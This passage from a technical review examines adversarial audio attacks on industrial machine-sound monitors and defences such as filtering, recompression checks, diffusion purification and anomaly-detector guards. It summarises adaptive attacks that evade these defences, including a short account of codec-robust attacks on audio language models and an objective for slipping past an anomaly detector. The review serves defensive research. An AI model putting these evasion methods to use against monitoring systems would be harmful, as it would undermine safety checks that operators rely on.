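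Coda and colleagues also shifted the attack by a random time at each training step so that it could play in a loop. At 10 dB SNR, it changed 30 to 37% of correct decisions on spoken commands, wherever in the loop the recording began. A version trained without the shifts changed 35% when perfectly aligned and less than 15% otherwise. The looping attack changed 15 to 20% against a second network with the same design and training data but unknown weights.

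It did better on the other dataset, which contains electrical emissions from 20 household devices, including a monitor, an alarm clock and a table fan. The classifier identifies the device from a tenth of a second of voltage measurements. At 10 dB SNR, the attack succeeded 70 to 73% of the time against both the known and the unknown network.

To test filtering, the team trained a separate classifier for each of a range of cutoff frequencies, using low-pass-filtered clean data. They then put the attacked recordings through the same filters. For comparison, they used the fast gradient sign method, which computes a new perturbation for each recording, and a standard universal attack. They adjusted the loudness of each attack so that the success rates were similar without filtering.

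| Data | In-band attack | Comparison attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | At least 32% at every cutoff | From 40% without filtering to below 20% at 500 Hz and lower |
| Household devices | 82% on average | From 70% to below 40% |

On spoken commands, a version of the team's own attack trained without the frequency penalty also fell below 20%, which is good evidence that the choice of frequencies made the difference. The in-band attack's 82% after filtering is higher than the comparison attacks' starting point of 70%, so either the team matched the attacks only roughly or filtering slightly helped the in-band attack.

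The experiment does not closely match factory conditions. Coda and colleagues did all the mixing digitally and left real-world tests to future work. Neither dataset contains machine sound, although the emissions of a table fan are at least a steady signal from a device with a motor. They also don't report how accurate the filtered classifiers were on clean recordings. A 500 Hz cutoff removes much of what distinguishes one spoken word from another, so some of these classifiers may have been too inaccurate to use.

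An attacker who knew about the filter could probably do better than these figures suggest, because the team computed the attack on the unfiltered network and never re-optimised it against the filtered ones. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022), a band-pass filter cut the success of a universal attack by 34%, and the researchers then designed a version that took the filter into account.

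Matching the spectrum so closely also makes the attack less effective. Against DeepSpeech at 5 dB SNR, it succeeded 50.5% of the time, barely more often than random noise at 48.3%. Without the logarithmic stage of training, it succeeded 73.6% of the time. The filter test did not include a comparison with random noise, so part of the in-band attack's success there may be ordinary masking. That would not reduce the threat to a defender, because masking noise in the right band is easier to make than an optimised attack.

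### Reasons to filter anyway

A filter still protects against attackers who don't know about it or can't produce sound in the band it keeps. Filtering roughly halved the success of the comparison attacks on spoken commands, and it required only retraining the classifier on filtered sound. If the monitor needs only low frequencies, the attacker also needs a loudspeaker that can play them. A phone can barely produce 96 Hz, and a loudspeaker that can play it as loudly as a pump is harder to hide.

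Filtering also removes high-frequency details that happen to separate the classes in the training data, so the network can't rely on them. The operator can measure how much energy the filter removes. A sudden rise is worth investigating, though it doesn't prove that someone is attacking.

One filter has to be analogue and sit between the microphone and the converter. At 16,000 samples a second, a 15 kHz tone produces the same numbers as a 1 kHz tone, so no later filter can separate them. Most audio converters include such a filter, but some cheap sensor boards may not.

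The main drawback of a frequency filter is that the operator has to know which frequencies matter. For a known bearing fault, the operator can calculate them from the formula. But a leak may hiss at several kilohertz, and a filter chosen for the bearing would remove that sound. This is a particular problem for anomaly detectors, which factories install to catch faults nobody has recorded yet.

### Comparing a recording with an altered copy

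A transform-and-compare check relies on the idea that attacks are fragile. A network should give almost the same answer for a clean recording and a slightly degraded copy, while a finely tuned perturbation may stop working when something disturbs it. If $f$ is the network, $g$ the alteration and $d$ a measure of distance between two outputs, the check flags recording $x$ if

$$d\left(f(x),\, f(g(x))\right) > t$$

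The operator sets the threshold $t$ using clean recordings. For a machine monitor, $d$ could be the change in the estimated probability of a fault. A clip is suspicious if this probability goes from 3% to 80% after compression, but a change from 45% to 55% might come from an early fault that is hard to classify, so the threshold has to allow for small changes like this.

The best-known check of this kind is for speech recognition. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, measured how many characters of the transcript changed under five alterations:

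- Resampling lowers the sample rate and raises it again, which loses the high frequencies.
- Quantisation rounds each sample to a coarse scale, here of 6 bits, or 64 levels.
- Filtering turns down the lowest and highest frequencies.
- Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, discards the phase, and reconstructs a waveform from what is left.
- Linear predictive coding describes each short stretch of speech as a noise source passing through a model of the vocal tract, then regenerates the speech from that description.

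They tested the alterations on 100 recordings and four digital attacks. Three were targeted, meaning that they aimed for a particular false sentence, and one was universal and only had to garble the transcript. Hussain and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack of their own. It searched for a perturbation $\delta$ that produced the target sentence $\tau$ both before and after the alteration, by minimising

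$$\ell(x + \delta,\, \tau) + \ell(g(x + \delta),\, \tau)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the transcript is from the target.

In the results below, the AUC is the chance that the output changes more for a randomly chosen attacked recording than for a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would again give 0.5. To bring the AUC below 0.5, the adaptive attack had to be louder than an attack on the undefended recogniser, and the last column shows by how much.

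| Alteration | Accuracy, targeted attacks | Accuracy, universal attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Extra loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 88% | 0.31 | 13 dB |
| Quantisation | 95 to 99% | 88% | 0.11 | 9 dB |
| Filtering | 99.5 to 100% | 86% | 0.45 | 1 dB |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 92% | 0.48 | 30 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 0.21 | 29 dB |

The check appears to work very well against fixed attacks, but the three simplest alterations fail against the adaptive attack. An AUC of 0.11 means attacked recordings usually changed less than clean ones, because the attacker had optimised them to be stable. A defender could flag unusually stable recordings, but the attacker could then aim for an ordinary amount of change.

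Mel inversion and linear predictive coding were much harder to defeat. Their AUCs were still 0.97 and 0.94 when the perturbation was limited to about 29 dB below the speech. This is a strong result against faint attacks, but the 29 dB figure compares the loudest peaks of the perturbation and the speech. Speech has high peaks relative to its average, so the average-power SNR would be lower. Defeating either alteration took a perturbation that people would clearly hear.

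Much of this resistance probably would not carry over to a machine monitor. Hussain and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of getting every part of a sentence right in both versions, whereas a monitor returns only a single label. Mel inversion may also have little effect, since most monitors convert the sound to a mel spectrogram anyway and never use the phase that inversion discards. Linear predictive coding may change the sound too much, because it replaces the source with noise and describes the spectrum with only 20 coefficients. A gearbox with dozens of separate tones would come out badly distorted even without an attack.

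The universal attack was the hardest to detect, and it is also the best suited to a loudspeaker. If 88% accuracy means the check wrongly flags 12% of clean recordings, a monitor that classifies a ten-second clip every ten seconds would produce about 1,000 false flags a day. The adaptive test used only targeted attacks, so it is unclear how much of the 88% accuracy would remain against an adaptive universal attack.

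### The in-band attack against the check

Coda and colleagues tried the same kind of check on their own attack and the two comparison attacks, all at 10 dB SNR. They measured the distance between the classifier's outputs instead of the character count, and used 800 clean and 800 attacked recordings. Each cell gives the AUC for spoken commands, then for household devices.

| Alteration | In-band attack | Standard universal attack | Fast gradient sign method |
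|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.60, 0.56 | 0.92, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.70 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 0.57, 0.54 | 0.74, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.88 |
| Resampling | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.65, 0.71 |
| Added random noise | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.95 | 0.82, 0.95 |

Detection of the in-band attack has an average AUC of 0.57 on speech and 0.56 on devices, close to guessing. If the scores for clean and attacked recordings follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 5% of clean recordings, a check with an AUC of 0.57 would catch about 8% of attacks, compared with 63% for a check with an AUC of 0.92.

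The reason resampling fails is fairly clear. The team halved the sample rate, which for speech keeps everything below 4 kHz, where most of the attack lies. Quantisation fails because an attack loud enough to play across a room is much larger than the rounding error. If 8 bits cover the full range of the signal, the typical rounding error is about 0.002 of full scale. In a recording with an average amplitude of 0.1, an attack at 10 dB SNR is about 14 times as large as that error. Rounding does overwhelm fainter perturbations. Those that fooled the undefended recogniser in the WaveGuard tests peaked at about 0.0025, while rounding to 6 bits can shift a sample by up to 0.016.

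The AUC for speech probably exaggerates how well the attack evades the check. At 10 dB SNR the attack failed on about two thirds of the commands, and a failed attack leaves the check little to detect. Coda and colleagues don't say that they excluded the failures. The figures for household devices are more convincing, because most of those attacks succeeded. All of these figures come from an attack that was not optimised to evade the check.

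### Recompression since 2025

Newer work has mostly replaced MP3 with neural codecs, networks trained to compress sound and rebuild it. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) used three of them to clean up speech before recognition. The table gives the percentage of words recognised incorrectly under a faint digital attack designed without accounting for the codec.

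| Treatment | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

At the very low bit rates used here, MP3 and Opus degraded wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack did. The neural codecs removed most of the attack's damage on both recognisers.

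A neural codec describes each moment of sound by choosing the nearest entry in a list of stored patterns, then does the same for what remains, several times over. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so Prescott and colleagues first ran an adaptive attack with BPDA, which computes gradients as if the codec changed nothing. With EnCodec in front of Whisper, only 7.1% of words were wrong, although the perturbation could be five times as large as before. An attacker who knows the defence and can use a larger perturbation should not do worse, so this was a sign of gradient masking. They then replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries, which has a useful gradient. Errors rose substantially, and the advantage of medium compression over light compression largely disappeared.

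*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that EnCodec compression stopped nearly every attack on a language model that accepts speech, but warned that an attacker who knew about it could adapt. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* by confining the attack to the parts of a sound that codecs preserve, mostly below 4 kHz. In their entirely digital experiment, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression, while the success rate of an ordinary perturbation trained against the same compression never exceeded 26%. Compression, like a filter, has to keep the parts of a sound that the listener needs, and an attack can use those same parts.

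These defences are easier to beat when the attacker doesn't need a particular wrong output, as on a machine monitor. In *IO-RAE* (2026), smoothing, filtering and compression hindered, to varying degrees, attacks meant to make a speech recogniser produce a chosen sentence, but the attacks still garbled the original close to 100% of the time. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a similar weakness for images, where JPEG compression and related defences fell to almost zero robust accuracy under adaptive attack.

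Compression can also remove information the classifier needs. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that detectors of synthetic speech performed well under noise but poorly under compression, even when the compressed speech sounded fine to people. The detectors depended on faint traces that compression discards. The sound of an early bearing fault may be just as faint, and a speech codec is not designed to preserve it. An operator would need to measure the monitor's miss rate on compressed recordings of real faults before using a codec.

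In the *Attacker's Noise* tests, full-strength spectral gating left 70% of the attacks working with the original audio files, but none with recordings of the same attacks played through a loudspeaker. Playback had apparently weakened the attacks enough for simple cleaning to stop them. This result favours the defender, but the attacker had not prepared for gating, and the target was a speech model. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test on machine sound, with an in-band attack played aloud and optimised against the filter or the recompression check.

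## Cleaning recordings with a diffusion model

Filters and codecs leave in any attack sound that shares the machine's frequencies. A generative model could do better because it has learned what clean recordings sound like and can replace whatever doesn't fit. The best-known such model for audio is AudioPure, from Wu and colleagues' *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. It adapts DiffPure, the image defence from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). AudioPure works well against faint perturbations of spoken words, but a model that removes unfamiliar sound from machine recordings may also remove the sound of a fault.

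### Noise first, then reconstruction

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to clean recordings in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate the noise present after each step. AudioPure uses DiffWave, a diffusion model of spoken digits with 200 such steps, but goes only a few steps in. It first adds the noise of $n$ steps to the recording $x$ all at once:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_n}\, z, \qquad \bar\alpha_n = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_n)$$

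Here $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the small constants $\beta_i$ set how much noise each step adds. AudioPure then removes the noise one step at a time. At each step the network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise, and the program computes

$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)\right) + \sigma_n z'$$

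where $\sigma_n$ sets the amount of fresh noise $z'$. The classifier receives the final result, $x_0$.

The first stage hardly shrinks the perturbation. If DiffWave follows the schedule the paper gives for a spectrogram version ($\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02), the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}$ is still 0.9997 after three steps. But the added noise has an amplitude of 0.024, which is 12 times the largest change to any sample under a limit of 0.002. The network was trained only on clean recordings, so once the noise masks the perturbation, it tends to reconstruct ordinary speech.

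More diffusion steps mask louder perturbations, but they also mask more of the speech. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off using a white-box attack with ten search steps. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. The SNR values are calculated for a recording with an average amplitude of 0.1.

| Largest change per sample | Lowest possible SNR | 1 noising step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
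|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 34 dB | 94 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 28 dB | 76 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 22 dB | 27 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 16 dB | 0 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

With ten noising steps, accuracy barely depends on the strength of the attack, so most of the errors probably come from the cleaning itself. Louder attacks defeat AudioPure, whose accuracy with five steps was 42% at a limit of 0.03 and zero at 0.05. An attack as loud as the one on the drone monitor would be in or above this range.

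### Results on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues used three noising steps by default and a limit of 0.002. The undefended classifier recognised every clean digit but only 1% of those attacked with 100 search steps. AudioPure scored 97% on clean recordings and 84% under attack, while adversarial training scored 100% and 71%. Against a black-box attack, adversarial training scored 92% and AudioPure 86%. On a second dataset, of four spoken keywords, AudioPure scored 91% on clean recordings but only 61% under a ten-step attack.

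Other learned cleaners did much worse. A speech-separation network trained to remove perturbations scored 98% on clean digits and 1% under an adaptive attack. Further training against attacks on the whole system raised its score under attack to 41%. A cleaner built on a generative adversarial network left only 8% of clean digits recognisable. A cleaner can therefore only work as well as it models clean sound, and an operator may have far less sound to train on than the makers of speech models.

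### Better gradients and lower scores

The attack on AudioPure was adaptive, using gradients computed through both the noising and the cleaning. Wu and colleagues found that averaging over more random draws barely changed the result. The attack's weakness is that it computed these gradients with the adjoint method. Ordinary back-propagation stores every intermediate result, which takes a lot of memory when a cleaner runs a large network many times. The adjoint method saves memory by recomputing those results with a numerical solver, but the solver's small errors can distort the gradient.

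In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method of attack with back-propagation through a shortened copy of the cleaner, which removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps. This lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on small images from 74% to 47%, and that of GDMP, another diffusion cleaner, from 76% under BPDA to 24%. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced the accuracy of diffusion cleaning from 71% under the adjoint attack to 47%.

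Nobody seems to have repeated the AudioPure test with direct gradients. If AudioPure's robust accuracy fell as far as DiffPure's, it would drop to about 57%, well below adversarial training. The fall could be smaller, since solver errors have little chance to accumulate over three steps. Three steps should also fit in memory without the adjoint method. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes computing the gradient directly through an image cleaner with nine steps.

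Strong tests still take a lot of computation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows the recommendations of recent image studies by using exact gradients, 200 search steps and 20 random draws per step, which means running the cleaner 4,000 times for each input. One successful attack in *Keep It Real* occupied two data-centre GPUs for two days. BPDA needs less computation, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that its "no change" stand-in fits these cleaners poorly because a diffusion model alters even clean images considerably.

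Besides using exact gradients, an attacker can strengthen an attack by making smooth, low-frequency changes that resemble the natural variation between images. DiffBreak does this instead of capping the change to each pixel. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced two standard diffusion cleaners to 0% on small images, though the new cleaner proposed in that paper held up much better. Like the in-band attack on filters, DiffBreak uses content that the defence is meant to keep.

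### How much the denoising adds

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that these image cleaners are poor at removing perturbations and are robust mainly because their randomness keeps an attacker from finding an effective direction. Speaker verification provides some evidence on whether this also applies to sound. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), Bai, Chen and colleagues compared AudioPure, using one noising step, with adding noise of amplitude 0.01. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

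| Defence | No attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Added noise only | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |

Against the fixed attack, adding plain noise worked as well as AudioPure. Denoising made a difference only once the attacker knew about the defence. Denoising may remove some perturbations, or it may make the gradient harder to follow. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Bai and colleagues describe an attack through the whole system but don't mention averaging over the random noise.

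### When the evidence is as faint as the attack

Like machine monitors, detectors of synthetic speech rely on faint traces that the attacker wants to hide, so they are a closer parallel than speech recognisers. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained a diffusion model on spectrograms of both genuine and synthetic speech, but strong cleaning still removed some of these traces. For one detector, switching from moderate to strong cleaning of every recording raised the equal error rate on unattacked speech from 1.9% to 6.3%. It also raised the rate under one attack from 20.8% to 24.4%, even though stronger cleaning should remove more of the perturbation.

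Their solution is a transform-and-compare check that uses light cleaning as the transform. The system cleans a recording strongly only if it looks much less genuine after the light cleaning. On test recordings, this cut the error under the same kind of attack from 62% to 4%, and the error without an attack was only 1.8%.

An attacker who knew about this check did much better, raising the error to 25%, because about two thirds of the attacks kept the change in score below the threshold. In the same test, the error was 17% with quantisation alone. The attack used BPDA with 20 search steps and eight random draws, so a stronger attack would probably raise the error above 25%.

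The check works in only one direction, which is useful for machine monitoring. A monitor built the same way would strongly clean a clip only if light cleaning made it look less healthy. If light cleaning erased a real but faint fault, the clip would look healthier, so the monitor would keep the original recording with the fault intact. The monitor would also leave false alarms uncorrected, because removing a fake fault makes a clip look healthier too.

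### A faint periodic click

Suppose a gearbox hums at an average amplitude of 0.1, and a chipped tooth adds 30 clicks a second, each lasting a millisecond with an amplitude of 0.02. The clicks have 29 dB less power than the hum, so they are about as faint as the perturbations that AudioPure removes well.

Let $c$ be the strength of the click pattern, measured as the square root of the clicks' summed squares over one second. Here it is 0.44. In a simplified model, $c$ follows a bell curve around zero in the training recordings, with variance $v$. After the first stage adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of $c$ is

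$$\hat c = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}\,(c + \sigma z)$$

so on average the cleaner keeps a fraction $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ of the clicks. In healthy recordings, the pattern occurs only by chance in the background hiss. If the hiss has an amplitude of 0.005, $v$ is 0.000025. If the training set consists of gearboxes with clicks of about this strength, $v$ is about 0.19.

| Noising steps | Clicks kept, trained on healthy sound | Clicks kept, trained on faults |
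|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 97% |

The cleaner removes the clicks because nothing like them occurs in healthy recordings, not because the noise destroys them. After three steps, the click pattern is still 18 times as strong as the noise's typical effect on it, so an engineer who knew what to look for could find it. A real diffusion model is more complex and may preserve some unfamiliar sounds, but its training data also bias it towards removing them.

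The same fractions apply to clicks from a loudspeaker. A cleaner trained on faults would pass fake clicks to the classifier, causing a false alarm. A cleaner trained on healthy sound would remove the fake clicks, but it would also remove real ones, so the classifier could miss faults even without an attack. Adding recorded faults to the training set helps only with those faults. A new kind of damage would still be treated roughly as in the middle column, which is a serious drawback for anomaly detectors. The operator could examine the sound that the cleaner removed, but that sound would contain both the attack and the fault.

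### Denoising tests on machines

*Denoising Induction Motor Sounds Using an Autoencoder* (2022) warns that a denoiser could remove the important features of an abnormal sound, making it pass as normal. But the study scored its denoiser by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the cleaned and original samples, which is a poor measure of whether signs of a fault survive. In the gearbox example, deleting every click would produce an error of only 0.12% of the recording's power. The study also trained a separate model for each condition of the motor, so an operator would have to diagnose the motor before choosing a denoiser.

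*Anomalous Sound Detection Based on Sound Separation* (2023) proposes isolating the target machine's sound before looking for anomalies. The separator learns from recordings of the machine running alone, for example before the factory starts work. It might remove a loudspeaker's sound if it is unlike the machine's. However, most of the training recordings would be of a healthy machine, so the separator could also remove the sound of a fault.

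Researchers could easily test whether cleaning makes a monitor miss more real faults by running the monitor with and without cleaning, with no attack, and comparing the miss rates. The MIMII recordings would be suitable if the cleaner had not been trained on data from the test machines. Any increase in misses would affect the operator every day, even without an attack.

### Computing time

With three noising steps, Wu and colleagues took 1.02 seconds to clean and classify a clip of about one second, compared with 0.10 seconds to classify it without cleaning. Bai and colleagues report 0.21 seconds per second of audio with the same number of steps and model of GPU. Longer recordings or more efficient code could explain the difference. One GPU could process live audio from four microphones at the faster speed, but not quite from one at the slower speed.

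Detecting slow wear doesn't require continuous monitoring. If a monitor checks ten seconds of sound every ten minutes, one GPU could serve nearly 60 machines even at the slower speed, but detecting a fan blade that breaks without warning does require continuous monitoring.

Kayhan and Yan's system takes 8 to 15 seconds per unattacked utterance and 31 to 52 seconds per attacked one, because attacks trigger the strong cleaning stage. An attacker who triggered that stage on every clip could make a monitor fall behind, even if none of the attacks changed a decision.

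Bai and colleagues propose a faster method that skips the denoising and adds noise chosen by a small network. It processes each second of audio in 0.014 seconds, and its error under their adaptive attack was 9 to 11%, about the same as AudioPure's. They trained the network on attacked speech, so a version for machine sounds would need attacked machine recordings for training.

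## Anomaly detectors as guards against unfamiliar sound

Out-of-distribution detection flags recordings that are unlike the training data, so a monitor can avoid relying on them instead of trying to clean them. Many factories already have suitable software in the anomaly detectors they use to find faults by sound. An operator could run one beside a fault classifier as a guard, or use it alone as the monitor. In both roles, a high anomaly score shows only that the sound is unusual, and the cause could be the machine or a loudspeaker.

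### The DCASE challenges

The main public tests of these detectors are the yearly challenges run by the research community DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events). *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (Koizumi, Kawaguchi et al., 2020) reports on the first machine-monitoring task, which drew 117 entries from 40 teams. For each machine, entrants received about 1,000 normal ten-second clips, taken from MIMII and a collection of recordings of toy cars and conveyors. They had to detect faults without any faulty clips to train on.

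Later tasks came closer to factory conditions. From 2021 the machines or their surroundings changed between training and testing. In 2022 each training set had 990 clips from the original conditions and 10 from the changed ones. *First-Shot Anomaly Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (Harada, Niizumi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the top five teams that year tuned their systems using example faults supplied for checking performance, so information about faults leaked into detectors meant to be built from normal sound alone. The 2023 task prevented this with a "first-shot" rule, under which the final test used machine types that entrants had not tuned for. The 2024 and 2025 tasks kept the rule. The 2026 task adds a second microphone further from the machine (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*).

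### Computing an anomaly score

The simplest DCASE detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. In the 2023 baseline, an encoder $E$ reduces five spectrogram frames of 128 bands each (640 numbers) to 8 numbers, and a decoder $D$ expands them again. Because the network trains only on normal sound, it should rebuild normal frames well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score of a recording $x$ is the average squared error,

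$$A(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| \phi_t - D(E(\phi_t)) \right\|^2$$

where $\phi_t$ is the group of frames around time $t$ and $T$ is the number of groups. The score fails if the autoencoder generalises too well and rebuilds faulty sounds too. In 2020 a detector of this type had an AUC of 0.54 on one fan and 0.86 on two others.

Another approach measures the distance to normal recordings in a learned feature space. A network $g$ turns each recording into a list of features, and the software compares them with their average $\mu$ over normal recordings. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

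$$A(x) = \sqrt{(g(x) - \mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (g(x) - \mu)}$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 is then half a standard deviation in one and five in the other, so the distance depends almost entirely on the second feature. Harada and colleagues applied this distance to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors instead of to learned features. They computed it once for the original conditions and once for the changed ones, and used the smaller result.

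A detector can also be a classifier trained against other sounds. Primus, Haunschmid and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Sound Detection as a Simple Binary Classification Problem*, trained networks to distinguish one machine's normal sound from unrelated recordings, and finished third in the 2020 challenge. If $p_w$ is the estimated probability that window $w$ of a clip is not the target machine's normal sound, the score is the average log-odds over all $W$ windows:

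$$A(x) = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w}$$

The best unrelated recordings came from other machines of the same type, recorded in the same way. If the unrelated recordings sound very different from the monitored machine, the network may learn some simple difference that is irrelevant to faults. On average, 128 unrelated recordings were enough to beat the autoencoder, except on toy conveyors.

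Harada and colleagues list scores for several detectors on the 2022 data. Each cell gives the AUC in the original conditions, then in the changed ones.

| Detector | Fan | Gearbox | Slide rail | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.66, 0.36 | 0.71, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.55, 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis distance on autoencoder errors | 0.68, 0.41 | 0.85, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.56 | 0.54, 0.53 |
| Small classifier (MobileNetV2) | 0.71, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.46 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.77 |
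| 2022 winner, a large combination of models | 0.74, 0.55 | 0.97, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.76 | 0.94, 0.82 |

Leaked information about faults raised the winner's scores, so a factory without example faults should expect lower ones. The fan column is the most relevant to attacks. The autoencoder's AUC of 0.36 means that it scored a healthy fan in changed conditions as more anomalous than a faulty fan 64% of the time, even with no attacker involved.

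### Strange machines and strange recordings

An operator needs to know whether the machine is behaving unusually and whether someone has tampered with the recording. A single anomaly score can't establish both. An attacker who wants a false alarm gets one when the detector flags a strange sound, and a guard that raises the same alarm as the monitor makes this easier.

Hiding a fault is harder, and how much harder depends on which variations the detector treats as normal. Suppose a fault raises one of four frequency bands by 6 dB, and the attacker uses a loudspeaker to raise the other three. A strict detector sums the squared deviations from a fixed normal spectrum. A tolerant detector has learned that heavy load makes the machine louder in every band, so it subtracts the average deviation before summing the squares.

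| Rise in the other three bands | Attack power in those bands, relative to the machine | Strict score | Tolerant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | No attack | 36 | 27 |
| 1 dB | 6 dB below | 39 | 19 |
| 3 dB | Equal | 63 | 7 |
| 6 dB | 5 dB above | 144 | 0 |

Real machines change speed and load, and a strict detector would raise an alarm each time, so the DCASE tasks since 2021 have rewarded detectors that tolerate these changes. Any sound the attacker adds makes the fault easier for a strict detector to detect, but with enough added sound a tolerant detector eventually treats the fault as a heavy load. Normalising each clip has the same effect, but here the detector learned the tolerance from the data.

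Even the strict detector can miss a fault. If a broken blade lowers a band by 6 dB, the attacker can restore the normal level by playing sound in that band with three quarters of its healthy power.

### A third output and its cost

An anomaly detector is more useful against forged faults if it has its own output, "recording not trustworthy", separate from "normal" and "fault". Someone would then respond to a strange sound by checking the microphone and its surroundings instead of stopping the machine.

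Unfortunately, a new kind of fault sounds strange too. If the guard marked all unfamiliar sound as untrustworthy, it would intercept the very faults that anomaly detectors are meant to find. The operator therefore has to investigate these warnings as well, and there may be many. With clips of $L$ seconds and a false-alarm rate $r$, continuous monitoring produces

$$\frac{86{,}400 \, r}{L}$$

false alarms a day. One-second clips and a rate of 1% give 864. Ten-second clips reduce this to 86, which is still one every 17 minutes. To have only one false alarm a week with one-second clips, the rate must be about 1 in 600,000. The 2022 DCASE test had 100 normal clips for each group of recordings, far too few to measure such a rate.

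Most of the warnings would also be wrong. If an attacker plays sound for one minute a day and the guard flags half of those 60 clips, 30 of the day's 894 warnings, or about 3%, would be correct.

Requiring several flags before warning the operator reduces false warnings. Suppose the guard warns only when it flags at least six one-second clips in the same minute. If false flags were independent and occurred 1% of the time, they would cause a warning about once every three weeks. Real false flags come in runs, for example when a forklift passes, so false warnings would be more frequent than that. An attacker could still disturb five clips a minute without causing a warning, but that would not hide a continuous fault from a monitor that also examines the other 55.

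The DCASE organisers also report a partial AUC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, because operators stop trusting a detector that raises too many alarms. The published values appear to use a standard rescaling in which guessing scores 0.5. If so, the 2022 winner's score of 0.57 on fans means it caught about 19% of faults on average over that range, compared with 5% for guessing. Its score of 0.86 on gearboxes corresponds to about 73%. Even this range includes false-alarm rates far too high for a factory, since a rate of 10% on ten-second clips gives 864 false alarms a day.

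*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) studies classifiers that are penalised less for rejecting an input the more an attacker has changed it. This suits an acoustic monitor, because a recording swamped by loud noise is useless anyway, while rejecting a nearly clean one loses good information. The paper's defence, CPR, clearly outperformed earlier ones under strong adaptive attacks, but it takes much more computation than an ordinary classifier because it searches for a small perturbation of every input before giving a result.

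An attacker can also trigger the third output on purpose by using a loudspeaker to make every recording untrustworthy. This disables the monitor, so the operator needs another way to check the machine in the meantime.

### Detectors that informed attackers evaded

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial images on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and evaded them all. Six worked much less well than believed even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as the digits.

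One of these methods resembles the feature-distance score. It compares the features of an image with those of training images that have the same label and flags the image if few of them are close. On the photographs, it failed without any adaptation by the attacker, since 80% of the adversarial images scored as more normal than the originals. On digits it did detect the fixed attack, so Carlini and Wagner included the detector in the attacker's objective. For an attack signal $d$ added to a recording $x$, the equivalent is

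$$\min_d \; \|d\|^2 + c \left[\, \ell(x + d) + \max\left(0,\; A(x + d) - t\right) \right]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the answer the attacker wants, $A$ is the anomaly score, $t$ is a typical score for normal recordings, and $c$ sets the balance between a quiet attack and a successful one. When the mixture's anomaly score is at or below $t$, the anomaly term in the attacker's objective is zero.

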